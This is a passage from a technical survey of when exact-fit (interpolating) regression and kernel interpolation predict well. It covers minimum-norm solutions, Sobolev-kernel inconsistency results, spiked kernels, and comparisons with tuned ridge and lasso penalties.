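*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the hidden-penalty argument to every ℓ_q norm with q above 1, including infinity. Once the strong coefficients are fixed, the weak features must exactly fit the residuals e that remain. With many independent weak features, the smallest ℓ_q norm their coefficients can have is close to ‖e‖/κ, where ‖e‖ is the Euclidean length of e and κ depends on the norm and the weak variances. Minimising any of these norms therefore penalises large residuals through their sum of squares,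 as in ridge regression. For q = 2, κ² equals τ.

If κ² is small compared with n, the strong coefficients are estimated accurately. But there must also be enough weak features to dilute the noise. For 10 strong features, 100,000 equal weak ones and 1,000 observations, Barzilai and Shamir's sufficient conditions are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Norm minimised | Variance of each weak feature must be far below | Number of observations must be far below |
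|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁.₅ | 0.2 | 2,200 |
| ℓ₂ | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| ℓ_∞ | 0.0000001 | 100,000 |

The weak features act as a heavy penalty under the ℓ_∞ norm unless their variance is tiny. The penalty is mild under the ℓ₁.₅ norm, but 100,000 weak features are barely enough to dilute the noise in 1,000 observations.

Adamczak and colleagues allow unequal weak variances and heavier tails for q between 1 and infinity. For q up to 2, they replace R with

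(Σ sⱼ^(q′/2))² / Σ sⱼ^(q′)

where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1 and the sums run over the weak features. At q = 2 this is the original R, and their sufficient conditions match the ones already known to be necessary.

The ℓ₁ norm is an exception. With normal features, its excess risk tends to zero, but only logarithmically. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the excess risk grows at least as fast as σ² ln n, with a probability that does not shrink, when the features take two opposite values and the noise has a suitable distribution. The difference probably arises because, among many normal features, a few are unusually large for any given observation, so small coefficients on those few can fit its noise. This isn't possible with two-valued features, which all have the same magnitude.

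## When does exact fit do harm that more data does not cure?

The weak features that make minimum-norm regression benign usually come from having very many inputs. Many problems have only a few inputs, such as age, dose and blood pressure, and observing more patients does not add any. An analyst who wants an exact fit to such data would naturally choose the smoothest surface through the points. With a fixed number of inputs, the error of this surface generally does not shrink to zero, however many observations there are.

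### Measuring smoothness

A kernel here is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel, for example, is e^(−‖x − x′‖/w), where the width w sets the scale of distance. Kernel regression predicts with a function Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), whose squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). The functions with finite norm form a reproducing-kernel Hilbert space. Kernel interpolation uses the function with the smallest norm that fits the data exactly, which is the limit of kernel ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero.

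This is minimum-norm linear regression with infinitely many features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, write the kernel as

K(x, x′) = Σ sⱼψⱼ(x)ψⱼ(x′)

where each pattern ψⱼ has an average square of 1 and any two patterns have an average product of zero. The numbers sⱼ, called eigenvalues, play the part of the feature variances. A function Σ cⱼψⱼ has squared norm Σ cⱼ²/sⱼ. For common kernels the eigenvalues are smaller for patterns that wiggle more, so a small norm means a smooth function.

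A Sobolev norm measures smoothness through derivatives. It sums (∫|Dg|^p)^(1/p) over a function g and all its partial derivatives Dg up to order k. The norm is equivalent to a kernel norm when p = 2 and k is above d/2, where d is the number of inputs. The Laplace kernel corresponds to k = (d + 1)/2, which is 2 for three inputs.

The smoothness index k has to exceed d/p. A bump of height 1 and small width δ has k-th derivatives of size about δ^(−k) over a volume of about δ^d, so they contribute about δ^((d−kp)/p) to the norm. If kp is less than d, this contribution goes to zero as the bump narrows, and no exact fit would be the smoothest. If kp is greater than d, the contribution grows as the bump narrows. A norm-minimising fit therefore avoids the narrow spikes that make a singular kernel work, and makes each bump about as wide as the neighbouring points allow.

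### Joining the dots

The effect is easy to calculate for the Laplace kernel with one input and evenly spaced training points. Let r be the gap between adjacent points divided by the kernel's width w. At a fraction t of the way from one point to the next, the prediction gives those two responses the weights

sinh((1 − t)r)/sinh(r) and sinh(tr)/sinh(r)

and gives every other response a weight of zero. If the kernel is much wider than the gap, the weights are close to 1 − t and t, so the curve joins adjacent points with straight lines, as in simplicial interpolation.

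An analyst might try to reduce the error by adjusting the width. If f is nearly constant across each gap, averaging over t gives the following errors.

| Kernel width, in gaps | Squared bias, as a share of f(x)² | Variance, as a share of σ² | Excess error if f(x)² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.67σ² |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.59 | 0.60σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.51σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.62σ² |
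| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90σ² |

A narrow kernel reduces the variance because the curve falls back to zero between the points, but it also loses the signal there. The best compromise in this example still has an error of about 0.5σ². Sample size is not in the table because the error depends only on the ratio of the kernel's width to the gap between points. More data shrink the gap, and the analyst can shrink the width to match, but this does not lower the minimum error.

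With a wide kernel, one response has at least half the weight at every new input. In the one-variable example of the singular kernel, this was true over 0.01% of the interval.

The same reasoning applies with d inputs. The typical distance between neighbouring training points is of order n^(−1/d), so a bump of that width fills a volume of order 1/n, and the n bumps together fill a constant share of the space. If a constant fraction of them rest on noisy responses, the error they cause does not shrink as n grows.

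### The negative results

*Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proved that Laplace-kernel interpolation is inconsistent when the input dimension d is fixed and odd. The proof assumes a smooth regression function that is not zero everywhere, noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input density bounded between two positive constants. With high probability, the excess risk exceeds a positive constant for every kernel width at once, so choosing the width from the data does not restore consistency.

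Their proof treats two cases, which correspond to the two ends of the table. If the width is at least on the order of the typical gap between points, the fit is smooth enough to stay close to each noisy response over a region of volume 1/n. If the width is much smaller, the fit is so close to zero between the points that it misses a fixed share of f. The two arguments overlap enough to cover every width. Rakhlin and Zhai required d to be odd only because the kernel norm then has a simple form using derivatives.

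Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, removed this restriction and proved inconsistency for every Sobolev kernel with k between d/2 and 3d/4, including fractional k. This range includes the Laplace kernel for every d above 2. The result assumes normally distributed noise and holds uniformly over kernel widths below 1. For evenly spaced inputs, *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proved inconsistency at any width for a broader set of kernels that depend only on x − x′, under assumptions on the kernel's frequency components.

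Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, proved a weaker conclusion for a large class of kernels. For any ε > 0, the error is at least of order n^(−ε), so it cannot shrink at any polynomial rate, including the minimax rate. This bound alone does not prove inconsistency, because an error of 1/ln n, like that of the Hilbert kernel with no bandwidth, also satisfies it.

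Fitting a constant share of the noise is enough to cause this harm, even without exact fit, because that share cannot be concentrated on a negligible number of points. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) considers every function whose training error is below σ² by at least a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest norm that interpolates. Under conditions like those of Buchholz, all such functions have an excess risk of at least a constant times σ². They include the functions produced by stopping gradient descent too late or using too small a ridge penalty.

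Haas and colleagues proved inconsistency in expectation for Sobolev kernels of any smoothness that depend only on the angle between inputs on a sphere. The result covers penalties up to order n^(−2k/d), when the squared norm is multiplied by the penalty and added to the average squared training error. This threshold appears to be sharp, since larger penalties that still shrink to zero give consistency for comparable kernels. A small explicit penalty can therefore make these methods consistent, but only if it shrinks more slowly than n^(−2k/d).

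The results also apply to some neural networks. When a network is wide enough and its weights change only slightly during training, it behaves like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. Haas and colleagues showed that overfitting with this kernel is inconsistent for standard ReLU networks of any fixed depth when the input dimension is fixed. The theorem does not cover networks whose weights change substantially during training.

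### A proof in three steps

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* extends the argument to norms with any p from 1 upwards and to solutions that only approximately minimise the norm. Suppose that k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, and consider every exact fit whose Sobolev norm is at most γ times the smallest possible. With high probability in large samples, all of these fits have an excess risk of at least

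C γ^(−pd/(kp−d))

where C is positive and does not depend on n. The noise may vary with the input, and the theorem covers many loss functions besides squared error. It assumes that the best possible predictor is itself smooth, and that inputs occur throughout a bounded region with a density between two positive constants.

The first step bounds the smallest norm from above by constructing an exact fit, since the smoothest exact fit cannot have a larger norm. Each training point gets a bump with a height equal to its response and a radius of half the distance to its nearest neighbour. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum passes through every point. A bump of width n^(−1/d) contributes about n^(kp/d − 1) to the p-th power of the norm, so all n bumps contribute about n^(kp/d).

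The second step is to find a constant fraction of training points that are both noisy and well separated. A point is noisy if its response would be a poor prediction at its own input, and well separated if no other training point lies within a small multiple of n^(−1/d). The nearest-neighbour distances are dependent, but each point can be the nearest neighbour of only a limited number of others. Moving one point therefore changes few of the distances, so the number of suitable points stays close to its average.

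In the third step, a Sobolev inequality limits how fast a smooth function can change. To move a fixed amount away from its value at xᵢ within a radius δ, the fit must contribute at least a multiple of δ^(d−kp) to the p-th power of the norm near xᵢ. For δ = un^(−1/d), where u is a small number, this minimum contribution is of order u^(−(kp−d)) n^(kp/d − 1) per point. If half of the noisy points had bumps this narrow, the total would exceed γ^p n^(kp/d) once u was small enough, so at least half must have wider bumps. Each wider bump keeps the prediction bad over a volume of at least a multiple of u^d/n. The number of these bumps is proportional to n, so their total volume is at least a constant that does not depend on n.

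The factor γ in the bound comes from the same trade-off. Allowing a larger norm permits narrower bumps, with u of order γ^(−p/(kp−d)), and u^d gives the factor in the theorem. With d = 3 inputs, p = 2 and k = 2, the bound falls as γ^(−6), so doubling the allowed norm lowers the guaranteed error 64-fold. An exact fit can be consistent only if the ratio of its norm to the minimum norm grows without limit.

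The proof needs the upper limit on k, 1.5d/p, to control the contribution of the closest pairs of points. With n random points, the smallest distance between any two is of order n^(−2/d), far below the typical gap. A very smooth norm becomes so large when a function takes different values at two points this close that a few such pairs can dominate the total. For p = 2, Buchholz expects a similar argument to work up to k = d, but explains that beyond this the closest pair determines the norm and the bound gives little information about ordinary points. He conjectures that smoother kernels are also inconsistent.

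### Errors in the slope

The error is worse if the analyst needs the slope of f as well as its value, for example to estimate how much a small change in dose would alter a response. When straight lines join n evenly spaced points on the unit interval, the noise adds a random error with variance 2σ²n² to the slope of each segment. With 1,000 points, the typical error in the slope is about 1,400σ, and it grows with more data.

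Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, proved a general version of this for Sobolev kernels. If the error is measured in a norm that includes derivatives up to order m, where 0 < m < k and m can be fractional, and f is smooth enough for this norm to be finite, then the expected squared error grows at least as fast as n^(2m/d − ε) for any ε > 0. The exponent agrees with the bump argument, since errors of fixed height and of width n^(−1/d) have squared m-th derivatives of order n^(2m/d).

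This result holds without an upper limit on k. The error diverges even in a norm that counts only half a derivative. For average squared error, which uses no derivatives, the same method gives only the n^(−ε) bound of Li and colleagues. Kernel ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty attains the minimax rate in these stronger norms. Yang takes this as evidence that tuning the penalty is necessary for the best rates.

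### Adding a spike to the kernel

Haas and colleagues showed that low dimension is not itself the obstacle. They replaced an ordinary smooth kernel K with

K(x, x′) + ρS(x, x′)

where S is a very narrow kernel that equals 1 when x = x′, and ρ is a small positive number. The new kernel has a sharp spike on top of a broad hill.

If the spike is narrower than the distance between the closest two training points, S is almost exactly zero for every pair. The matrix of kernel values is then K + ρI, where K now stands for the matrix of smooth-kernel values and I is the identity matrix. The coefficients of the exact fit are

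a = (K + ρI)⁻¹y

which are the coefficients of kernel ridge regression with a penalty of ρ on the squared norm, added to the sum of squared training errors. Away from the data, the spikes vanish and the prediction is the ridge prediction. At a training input xᵢ, the spike adds ρaᵢ. The equation above can be rearranged as y − Ka = ρa, so this addition is precisely the ridge residual, and the curve passes through the point.

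The spikes have to be extremely narrow. If 1,000 points are spread at random over the unit interval, a point is on average 0.0005 from its nearest neighbour, but the closest pair is only about 0.000001 apart. With n points in d dimensions, the closest pair is about n^(−2/d) apart, so spikes narrower than this fill a total volume of order 1/n at most. Bumps of width n^(−1/d) fill a share of the volume that does not shrink as n grows.

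Haas and colleagues proved that, with suitable choices of ρ and spike width, the exact fit is consistent for a large class of distributions in any fixed dimension. If f has Sobolev smoothness β above d/2 and the smooth kernel is smoother than f, the error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)) (ln n)², which is the minimax rate apart from the logarithmic factor. This does not contradict the negative results, because the spiked kernel generates the same functions as a Sobolev kernel but with a different norm, and its solution is far from the smallest in the original norm.

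The repair keeps the exact fit, but the spike height ρ still needs tuning. It has the same effect on new predictions as a ridge penalty, so a poor choice of ρ does as much damage as a poor choice of penalty.

Haas and colleagues also adapted the spike to neural networks by adding a small, rapid sine wave, with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100, to the ReLU function in each hidden unit. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points around a circle. The standard network's test error rose as it fitted the noise, whereas the modified network fitted all 15 points with nearly the lowest achievable test error. Removing the sine waves after training left a smooth curve close to the true function. Other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well. The experiment shows only that the idea can work on a very small problem.

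### How the eigenvalues determine the harm

The inconsistency theorems prove that the error stays above some constant but do not give its size. Mallinar and co-workers, who proposed the classes benign, tempered and catastrophic in 2022, estimated it from the kernel's eigenvalues. Their calculation treats the features as independent normal variables. Haas and colleagues describe it as semi-rigorous, because the patterns ψⱼ of a real kernel have a structure that such variables lack.

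Under this simplification, first find the number κ for which

Σ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) = n

Here κ acts as the implicit penalty, and each term is the share of pattern j that the fit recovers. If D is the sum of the squares of these shares, the noise raises the expected squared error on new cases from σ² to σ²n/(n − D).

If the estimator recovers a few patterns almost fully and a very large number slightly, D is small compared with n and the noise adds little to the error. If the recovered shares drop abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0, D is close to n and the error is very large. How abruptly they drop depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall.

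| Eigenvalues sⱼ | Limit of D/n | Excess risk from noise | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(j (ln j)^c), with c > 1 | 0 | tends to 0 | Benign |
| j^(−a), with a > 1 | 1 − 1/a | tends to (a − 1)σ² | Tempered |
| Falling faster than any power of j | 1 | grows without limit | Catastrophic |

The first row matches the benign case that Bartlett, Long and colleagues identified for linear regression. Sobolev kernels belong in the second row, with a = 2k/d, so a smoother norm does more harm. The very smooth Gaussian kernel belongs in the third row. Adding any fixed ρ > 0 to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as the spike does, moves a kernel from the second row to the first, because D then grows only as n^(1/a).

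For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, a is 1 + 1/d, so the predicted excess risk is σ²/d. In one dimension this gives σ², but the exact value for a wide kernel is two thirds of σ². The simplification therefore gives the right class but the wrong amount, at least in one dimension. The formula also predicts that the excess risk falls to about 0.1σ² in ten dimensions and 0.01σ² in a hundred. The rigorous proofs do not track how their constants depend on d, so they neither confirm nor contradict this prediction.

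### Many inputs

If the number of input variables grows with the sample, ordinary kernels can interpolate successfully without an added spike. According to Rakhlin and Zhai, Liang and Rakhlin studied samples about as large as the number of input variables and attributed the implicit regularisation to the kernel's curvature, the high dimension and favourable geometry in the data.

An example shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The Gaussian kernel e^(−‖x − x′‖²/2) then equals e^(−1 + xᵀx′). For two different inputs, xᵀx′ is typically about 0.03 in size, so the kernel is close to (1 + xᵀx′)/e, the kernel of a linear function with an intercept. On the diagonal, where x = x′, this linear kernel equals 2/e ≈ 0.74, but the Gaussian kernel equals 1. The penalty is the difference of 0.26, which is added to every diagonal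 entry and to almost nothing else.

In high dimensions, kernel interpolation is approximately linear ridge regression plus a spike at each training point that corrects the prediction to match the data. The top of an ordinary Gaussian kernel acts as this spike because every new input is far from all the training points compared with the kernel's width. In low dimensions, more data bring the training points closer together until neighbouring points are well within a kernel's width of each other, and the spike disappears.

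The penalty removes noise, but as in linear regression, the signal must also lie in relatively few strong directions of the data. The kernel's shape also limits which functions the fit can learn. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, proved that common kernels that treat all directions alike are inconsistent in high dimensions unless f is a low-degree polynomial. In the example, the kernel retains little beyond the constant and linear terms, so the fit misses more complicated functions even without noise.

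High dimension makes it possible for kernel interpolation to predict well but does not guarantee it. *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) divides high-dimensional problems into those where kernel interpolation is optimal, suboptimal or inconsistent.

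## How much does exact fit cost compared with the best penalty?

Minimum-norm regression and kernel interpolation can both have an excess risk that vanishes as the sample grows, but a penalised fit to the same data may still predict better. The exact fit's prediction error can be less than 0.1% higher than that of the best penalised fit, or more than ten times as high, depending mainly on the noise and on how far the features outnumber the observations.

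### Exact fit against tuned ridge

Take again n observations of p uncorrelated features with variance 1, where p/n = γ and the true coefficients β have squared length r². Ridge regression here minimises the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Hastie and colleagues, whose formula for the minimum-norm solution produced the double-descent table, also derived the excess risk for every λ. It is smallest at

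λ* = γσ²/r²

and then tends to

(r²/2γ) [√((1 − γ + λ*)² + 4γλ*) − (1 − γ + λ*)]

If the analyst sums the squared training errors instead of averaging them, the best penalty is n times larger. It then equals the noise variance σ² divided by the average squared coefficient r²/p. For a single coefficient β, this is σ²/β².

Tuned ridge can predict slightly better or much better than the minimum-norm solution, as two examples with r² = 1 show. In a low-noise example with γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the excess risk is 0.5100 for the minimum-norm solution and 0.5096 for tuned ridge. Nearly all of this error arises because half of β, measured by squared length, lies outside the space that the observations span, and no ridge penalty can recover it. In a noisy example with γ = 1.1 and σ² = 1, the excess risk is 10.09 for the minimum-norm solution and 0.64 for tuned ridge.

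Under the same theory, the training error of the best penalised fit tends to λ* times the excess risk, plus σ²(1 − γ). This is about 2% of the noise variance in the low-noise example and 61% in the noisy one. Exact fit therefore adds almost no risk in the low-noise example partly because the best penalised fit nearly interpolates too.

For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the values used earlier for double descent, the formulas give these results.

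| p/n | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty | Training error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 | 0.34 |
| 1.8 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 4.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 4.96 | 4.96 | 0.17 |

The peak at p = n disappears with the best penalty, because ridge adds nλ to each eigenvalue of XXᵀ and so keeps the smallest ones away from zero.

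Nakkiran and co-workers proved in 2020 that, with equal-variance normal features, the error of tuned ridge regression never rises as the sample grows. The minimum-norm solution has no such guarantee. With 900 features, increasing the sample from 500 to 818 observations lowers p/n from 1.8 to 1.1. This triples the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution, from 3.47 to 10.45, but reduces that of ridge with the best penalty from 2.93 to 1.98.

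Tuning the ridge penalty can also reverse the advice on how many features to use. Hastie and colleagues find that when part of the signal lies in features the analyst left out, tuned ridge predicts best with the number of features p close to the sample size n, where exact fit predicts worst.

Hastie and colleagues show that some positive penalty always beats exact fit when the signal has no preferred direction among the features, as in these examples. If the signal lies mainly in a few strong features, the weak ones may already provide all the regularisation needed.

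### A minimum price for every exact fit

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, derived a limit that applies to every rule for choosing among the exact solutions, including any rule that might come closer to the best penalty than the minimum-norm rule does.

Any exact solution b satisfies Xb = y = Xβ + ε, and therefore

X(b − β) = ε

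The error in the coefficients must reproduce the noise at the training inputs. With equal-variance features, the excess risk is the squared length of b − β. The shortest vector that satisfies the equation is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, so no exact solution can have an excess risk below

εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

To reach this limit, an analyst would have to know β already and pick the exact solution closest to it. Giving the features unequal variances does not avoid the limit, because the same limit applies once the analyst rescales them to have variance 1.

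For normally distributed features, the average of this minimum price is σ²n/(p − n − 1). With 1,000 observations it takes the following values.

| Features | Minimum excess risk of any exact fit |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.11σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.010σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010σ² |

If p/n tends to a constant γ > 1, the extra error from exact fit tends to σ²/(γ − 1), so exact fit can be consistent only if p/n grows without bound. Muthukumar and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, σ²n/p, for other features with light tails, and a bound smaller by a factor of ln n for bounded features such as sine waves.

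Sine waves also show where the ratio n/p comes from. Suppose an analyst fits 100,000 waves of different frequencies to 1,000 evenly spaced points. Each pattern in the data matches 100 waves that coincide at every training point and differ elsewhere. The minimum-norm solution gives each of these waves a hundredth of the coefficient a single wave would need. The squares of the 100 coefficients add up to 100 × (1/100)², or a hundredth, of the single wave's squared coefficient, and the error from noise falls by the same factor. But if the true function is one of those waves, it also receives only 1% of its coefficient, an effect Muthukumar and colleagues call signal bleed.

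In the earlier benign example, with 100,000 weak features, the variance is about 0.02σ². Half of this is the minimum that exact fit adds. An ordinary regression on the 10 strong features would have only the other half.

The limit applies to predictions that are linear in a fixed set of p features. It does not cover the singular kernel, which achieves the minimax rate while interpolating the data, even with a single input.

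Muthukumar and colleagues also explain how a ridge penalty avoids the extra error of an exact fit. Ridge regression with penalty λ added to the sum of squared errors gives the same coefficients on the original features as a minimum-norm exact fit with n artificial features added. Each artificial feature equals √λ at its own training point and zero at every other input. Like the spikes added to a kernel, these features fit the residuals without affecting new predictions.

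### Sparse signals

The disadvantage of exact fit is clearest when only a few features matter. The lasso minimises the squared training error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If k of the true coefficients are nonzero and λ suits the noise level, its excess risk is of order σ²k ln(p)/n under standard conditions.

Suppose k = 10 and p = 2n. Ignoring constants, the lasso's excess risk falls from 0.076σ² with 1,000 observations to 0.00015σ² with a million. Every linear interpolator has an average excess risk of at least about σ² at both sample sizes, so none can be consistent here, although the lasso is.

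As λ goes to zero, the lasso becomes the minimum-ℓ₁-norm exact solution. This keeps the signal concentrated on few features but, as the comparison of norms showed, it also concentrates the noise. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that its excess risk can be as large as a constant times σ²/ln(p/n), using an example with no signal at all. Chatterji and Long (2022), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, extended the lower bound to real signals and to mixtures of strong and weak features. If an exact solution has at most s non-zero coefficients, where s is at least n, its excess risk is with high probability at least a constant times

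σ²n / (s ln²(3p/s))

The theorem requires many more observations than strong features, and noise that is not too small compared with the signal.

The proof bounds how large a few coefficients must be to fit the noise. The noise vector has a squared length of about σ²n. If all the features have variance 1, multiplying by X lengthens a coefficient vector with s non-zero entries by at most a factor of order √s ln(3p/s). The coefficients that fit the noise must therefore have a squared length of at least order σ²n/(s ln²(3p/s)). This squared length is also their contribution to the excess risk. Giving the weak features a smaller variance makes no difference, because their coefficients must grow to compensate. If the solution uses the strong features to fit the noise, it distorts their coefficients and adds bias.

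The minimum-ℓ₁-norm solution has at most n non-zero coefficients, so its excess risk is at least of order σ²/ln²(3p/n). Chatterji and Long give an example with p = n², five strong features, and weak features with variance 1/n². Even though the signal is sparse, the minimum-ℓ₁-norm solution has a larger excess risk, at least of order 1/ln² n, than the minimum-ℓ₂-norm solution, whose excess risk is of order 1/n. With a million observations, these are about 0.005 and 0.000001, ignoring constants.

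These bounds leave open whether an analyst who uses the ℓ₁ norm should stop just short of an exact fit. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, compared exact fits with near fits when p and n grow in proportion. (Grokking is a late drop in a neural network's test error, long after the network has fitted its training data.) They studied solutions that minimise

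‖y − Xb‖ + c‖b‖_q

where ‖b‖_q is the ℓ_q norm and c is the penalty. Since the training error is not squared here, a small positive penalty still gives an exact fit, and training error appears only once c passes a threshold.

For the ℓ₁ norm with noisy data, Kur and colleagues proved that accepting a little training error lowers the prediction error. The same is true of the ℓ₂ norm, and of every norm between the two if the true coefficients follow a normal distribution.

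For norms strictly between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, however, an exact fit predicts better than a near fit even with noise, if the non-zero coefficients are few compared with the observations and the features greatly outnumber the observations. This result compares only penalties close to the threshold, so a much larger penalty might still do better than both. The exact fit also has at least the minimum extra error that comes with interpolation, which a lasso with a suitable penalty avoids.

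### Fitting the signal first

No single norm both concentrates a sparse signal and spreads the noise well, so Muthukumar and colleagues proposed a two-step hybrid interpolator. The first step estimates the coefficients with a method suited to the signal, such as the lasso. The second fits the remaining residuals exactly with the minimum-ℓ₂-norm solution and adds this to the first estimate, which gives the exact solution closest to that estimate.

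With equal-variance features, the hybrid's error splits neatly. Let e be the error in the first estimate, and let P be the projection onto the space that the observations span. The coefficient error of the hybrid is then (I − P)e + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. These two parts are at right angles, so

excess risk = ‖(I − P)e‖² + εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

The first term is at most ‖e‖², the excess risk of the first estimate, and the second is exactly the smallest excess risk that an exact fit can have. If the first estimate comes from the lasso or a similar method, the total excess risk is of order σ²k ln(p)/n + σ²n/p. The best available first estimate replaces ln(p) with ln(p/k), and Muthukumar and colleagues show that no interpolator can improve on the resulting rate.

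Adding irrelevant features makes the signal harder to find but makes it easier to spread the noise across them. Ignoring constants, the two parts are as follows for 1,000 observations and 10 non-zero coefficients.

| Features | Error from finding the signal | Error from fitting the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.069σ² | 0.100σ² | 0.169σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.092σ² | 0.010σ² | 0.102σ² |
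| 1,000,000 | 0.115σ² | 0.001σ² | 0.116σ² |

The total error is smallest at about n²/k features, which is 100,000 here. In simulations by Muthukumar and colleagues with 5,000 observations and 500 non-zero coefficients, the hybrids' error stayed close to the lowest possible with an exact fit at all three noise levels tested.

The hybrid shows that an exact fit can predict almost as well as the best penalised fit, but its first step is itself a penalised fit. Stopping after that step would give a simpler model and, when p is large, a slightly lower error. Muthukumar and colleagues call the second step artificial and conclude that interpolation is "practically always suboptimal" compared with regularisation that removes the noise.

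### Costs that the average error hides

Exact fit can also make predictions less robust. Peng and Yang's adversary exploited noise by moving new inputs onto noisy training points. Donhauser and co-workers proved in 2021 that a ridge penalty can improve robustness in both linear regression and linear classification, even when the responses contain no noise.

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose the features are normal with equal variance, p = 2n, r² = 1 and there is no noise. The minimum-norm solution is the projection of β onto the space that the observations span. It has a component of length ½ along β and another of length ½ at right angles to β. Moving a new input in the direction of the second component changes the prediction but not the correct response.

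If an adversary can shift each input by up to 0.5 in any direction at right angles to β, the exact fit's average squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.84. Ridge with λ = 0.3 has a slightly higher error without an attack (0.53) but a lower one under attack (0.81), a gain of only 4%. Some positive penalty always helps against the attack in this setting, because a small λ raises the ordinary error only in proportion to λ² but shrinks the misdirected component in proportion to λ.

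An estimator can also do well on average but very badly on a few training samples. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) studies how the excess risk, averaged over the noise and the true coefficients, varies with the training inputs. With a noise variance of 1, the minimum-norm solution's excess risk is a fixed bias plus the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. If one observation is almost a linear combination of the others, the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, so the sum is very large.

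For fixed n and p, Zhu and Lu prove that the probability of this sum exceeding a large value x is of order

x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2)

With 20 observations and 24 features, the probability of a large error falls as the error's size to the power −2.5, so an error ten times larger is only about 300 times rarer. With 21 features the exponent is −1, and the average excess risk is infinite.

Ridge limits the risk because, for each eigenvalue s of XXᵀ/n, it replaces 1/s with s/(s + λ)², which never exceeds 1/(4λ). In the noisy example with γ = 1.1, tuned ridge therefore has an excess risk of at most 1.23 for any training inputs. The minimum-norm solution's excess risk averages 10.09 in the same example and has no upper limit.

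When p and n grow in proportion, the probability that the minimum-norm solution's risk exceeds its typical value by a fixed amount falls roughly as e^(−|1 − γ| n ln(n)/2). For ridge with a fixed penalty, it falls at least as fast as e^(−cn²) for some positive c. Both probabilities quickly become negligible. With 100 observations and 200 features, the leading term for the minimum-norm solution is about 10^(−100), so its heavier tail matters mainly for small samples or when p is close to n.

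Ordinary least squares with fewer features than observations has the same kind of tail without interpolating, so exact fit is not the root cause. But Zhu and Lu show that when p exceeds n, every exact linear fit has this problem, because the minimum extra error from fitting exactly depends on the same small eigenvalues.

### Does exact fit spare the analyst a choice?

The comparisons so far assume that the analyst knows the best penalty, which depends on the unknown noise and signal. The minimum-norm solution needs no penalty, and a badly chosen penalty can make predictions worse than using none. For the two examples with r² = 1, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives the following excess risks.

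| Penalty | Low noise (γ = 2, σ² = 0.01) | High noise (γ = 1.1, σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact fit) | 0.510 | 10.09 |
| A tenth of the best | 0.510 | 1.29 |
| Best | 0.510 | 0.64 |
| Ten times the best | 0.523 | 0.86 |

In the low-noise example, tuning the penalty improves prediction very little, and a penalty ten times too large predicts worse than exact fit, so an analyst could reasonably skip tuning. With high noise, a penalty ten times too large or too small still removes most of the error.

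An analyst can usually choose a good penalty from the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each response from a fit to all the others, and for ridge regression a single fit gives all n predictions. Hastie and colleagues prove that, with equal-variance features, choosing λ this way gives the same limiting risk as the best λ, provided the search range includes the best λ and stays away from zero.

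One possible advantage of interpolation is that it does not require the noise variance, σ², but Muthukumar and colleagues point out that some penalised methods don't require it either. The square-root lasso, the estimator that Kur and colleagues studied with q = 1, has a suitable penalty that does not depend on σ².

An analyst who fits the data exactly can still change the error through other choices, such as the number of features and the scale of the weak ones. In the noisy example, increasing p/n from 1.1 to 5 would cut the minimum-norm solution's excess risk from 10.09 to 1.05 if r² stayed the same. That is still worse than predicting zero everywhere, which has an excess risk of 1.

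## Can the best penalty be zero or negative?

When the signal lies in a few strong features, the implicit penalty from many weak features can be larger than the noise level warrants. Adding an explicit ridge penalty then makes predictions worse, so the best explicit penalty can be zero or negative.

These results are easy to overstate because they can support three different claims. Interpolation is allowed if an exact fit predicts nearly as well as the best estimator. Near-interpolation is required if every estimator with more than a small training error predicts worse than the best one. Exact interpolation is optimal only if no estimator with a positive training error predicts better.

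### Subtracting the implicit penalty

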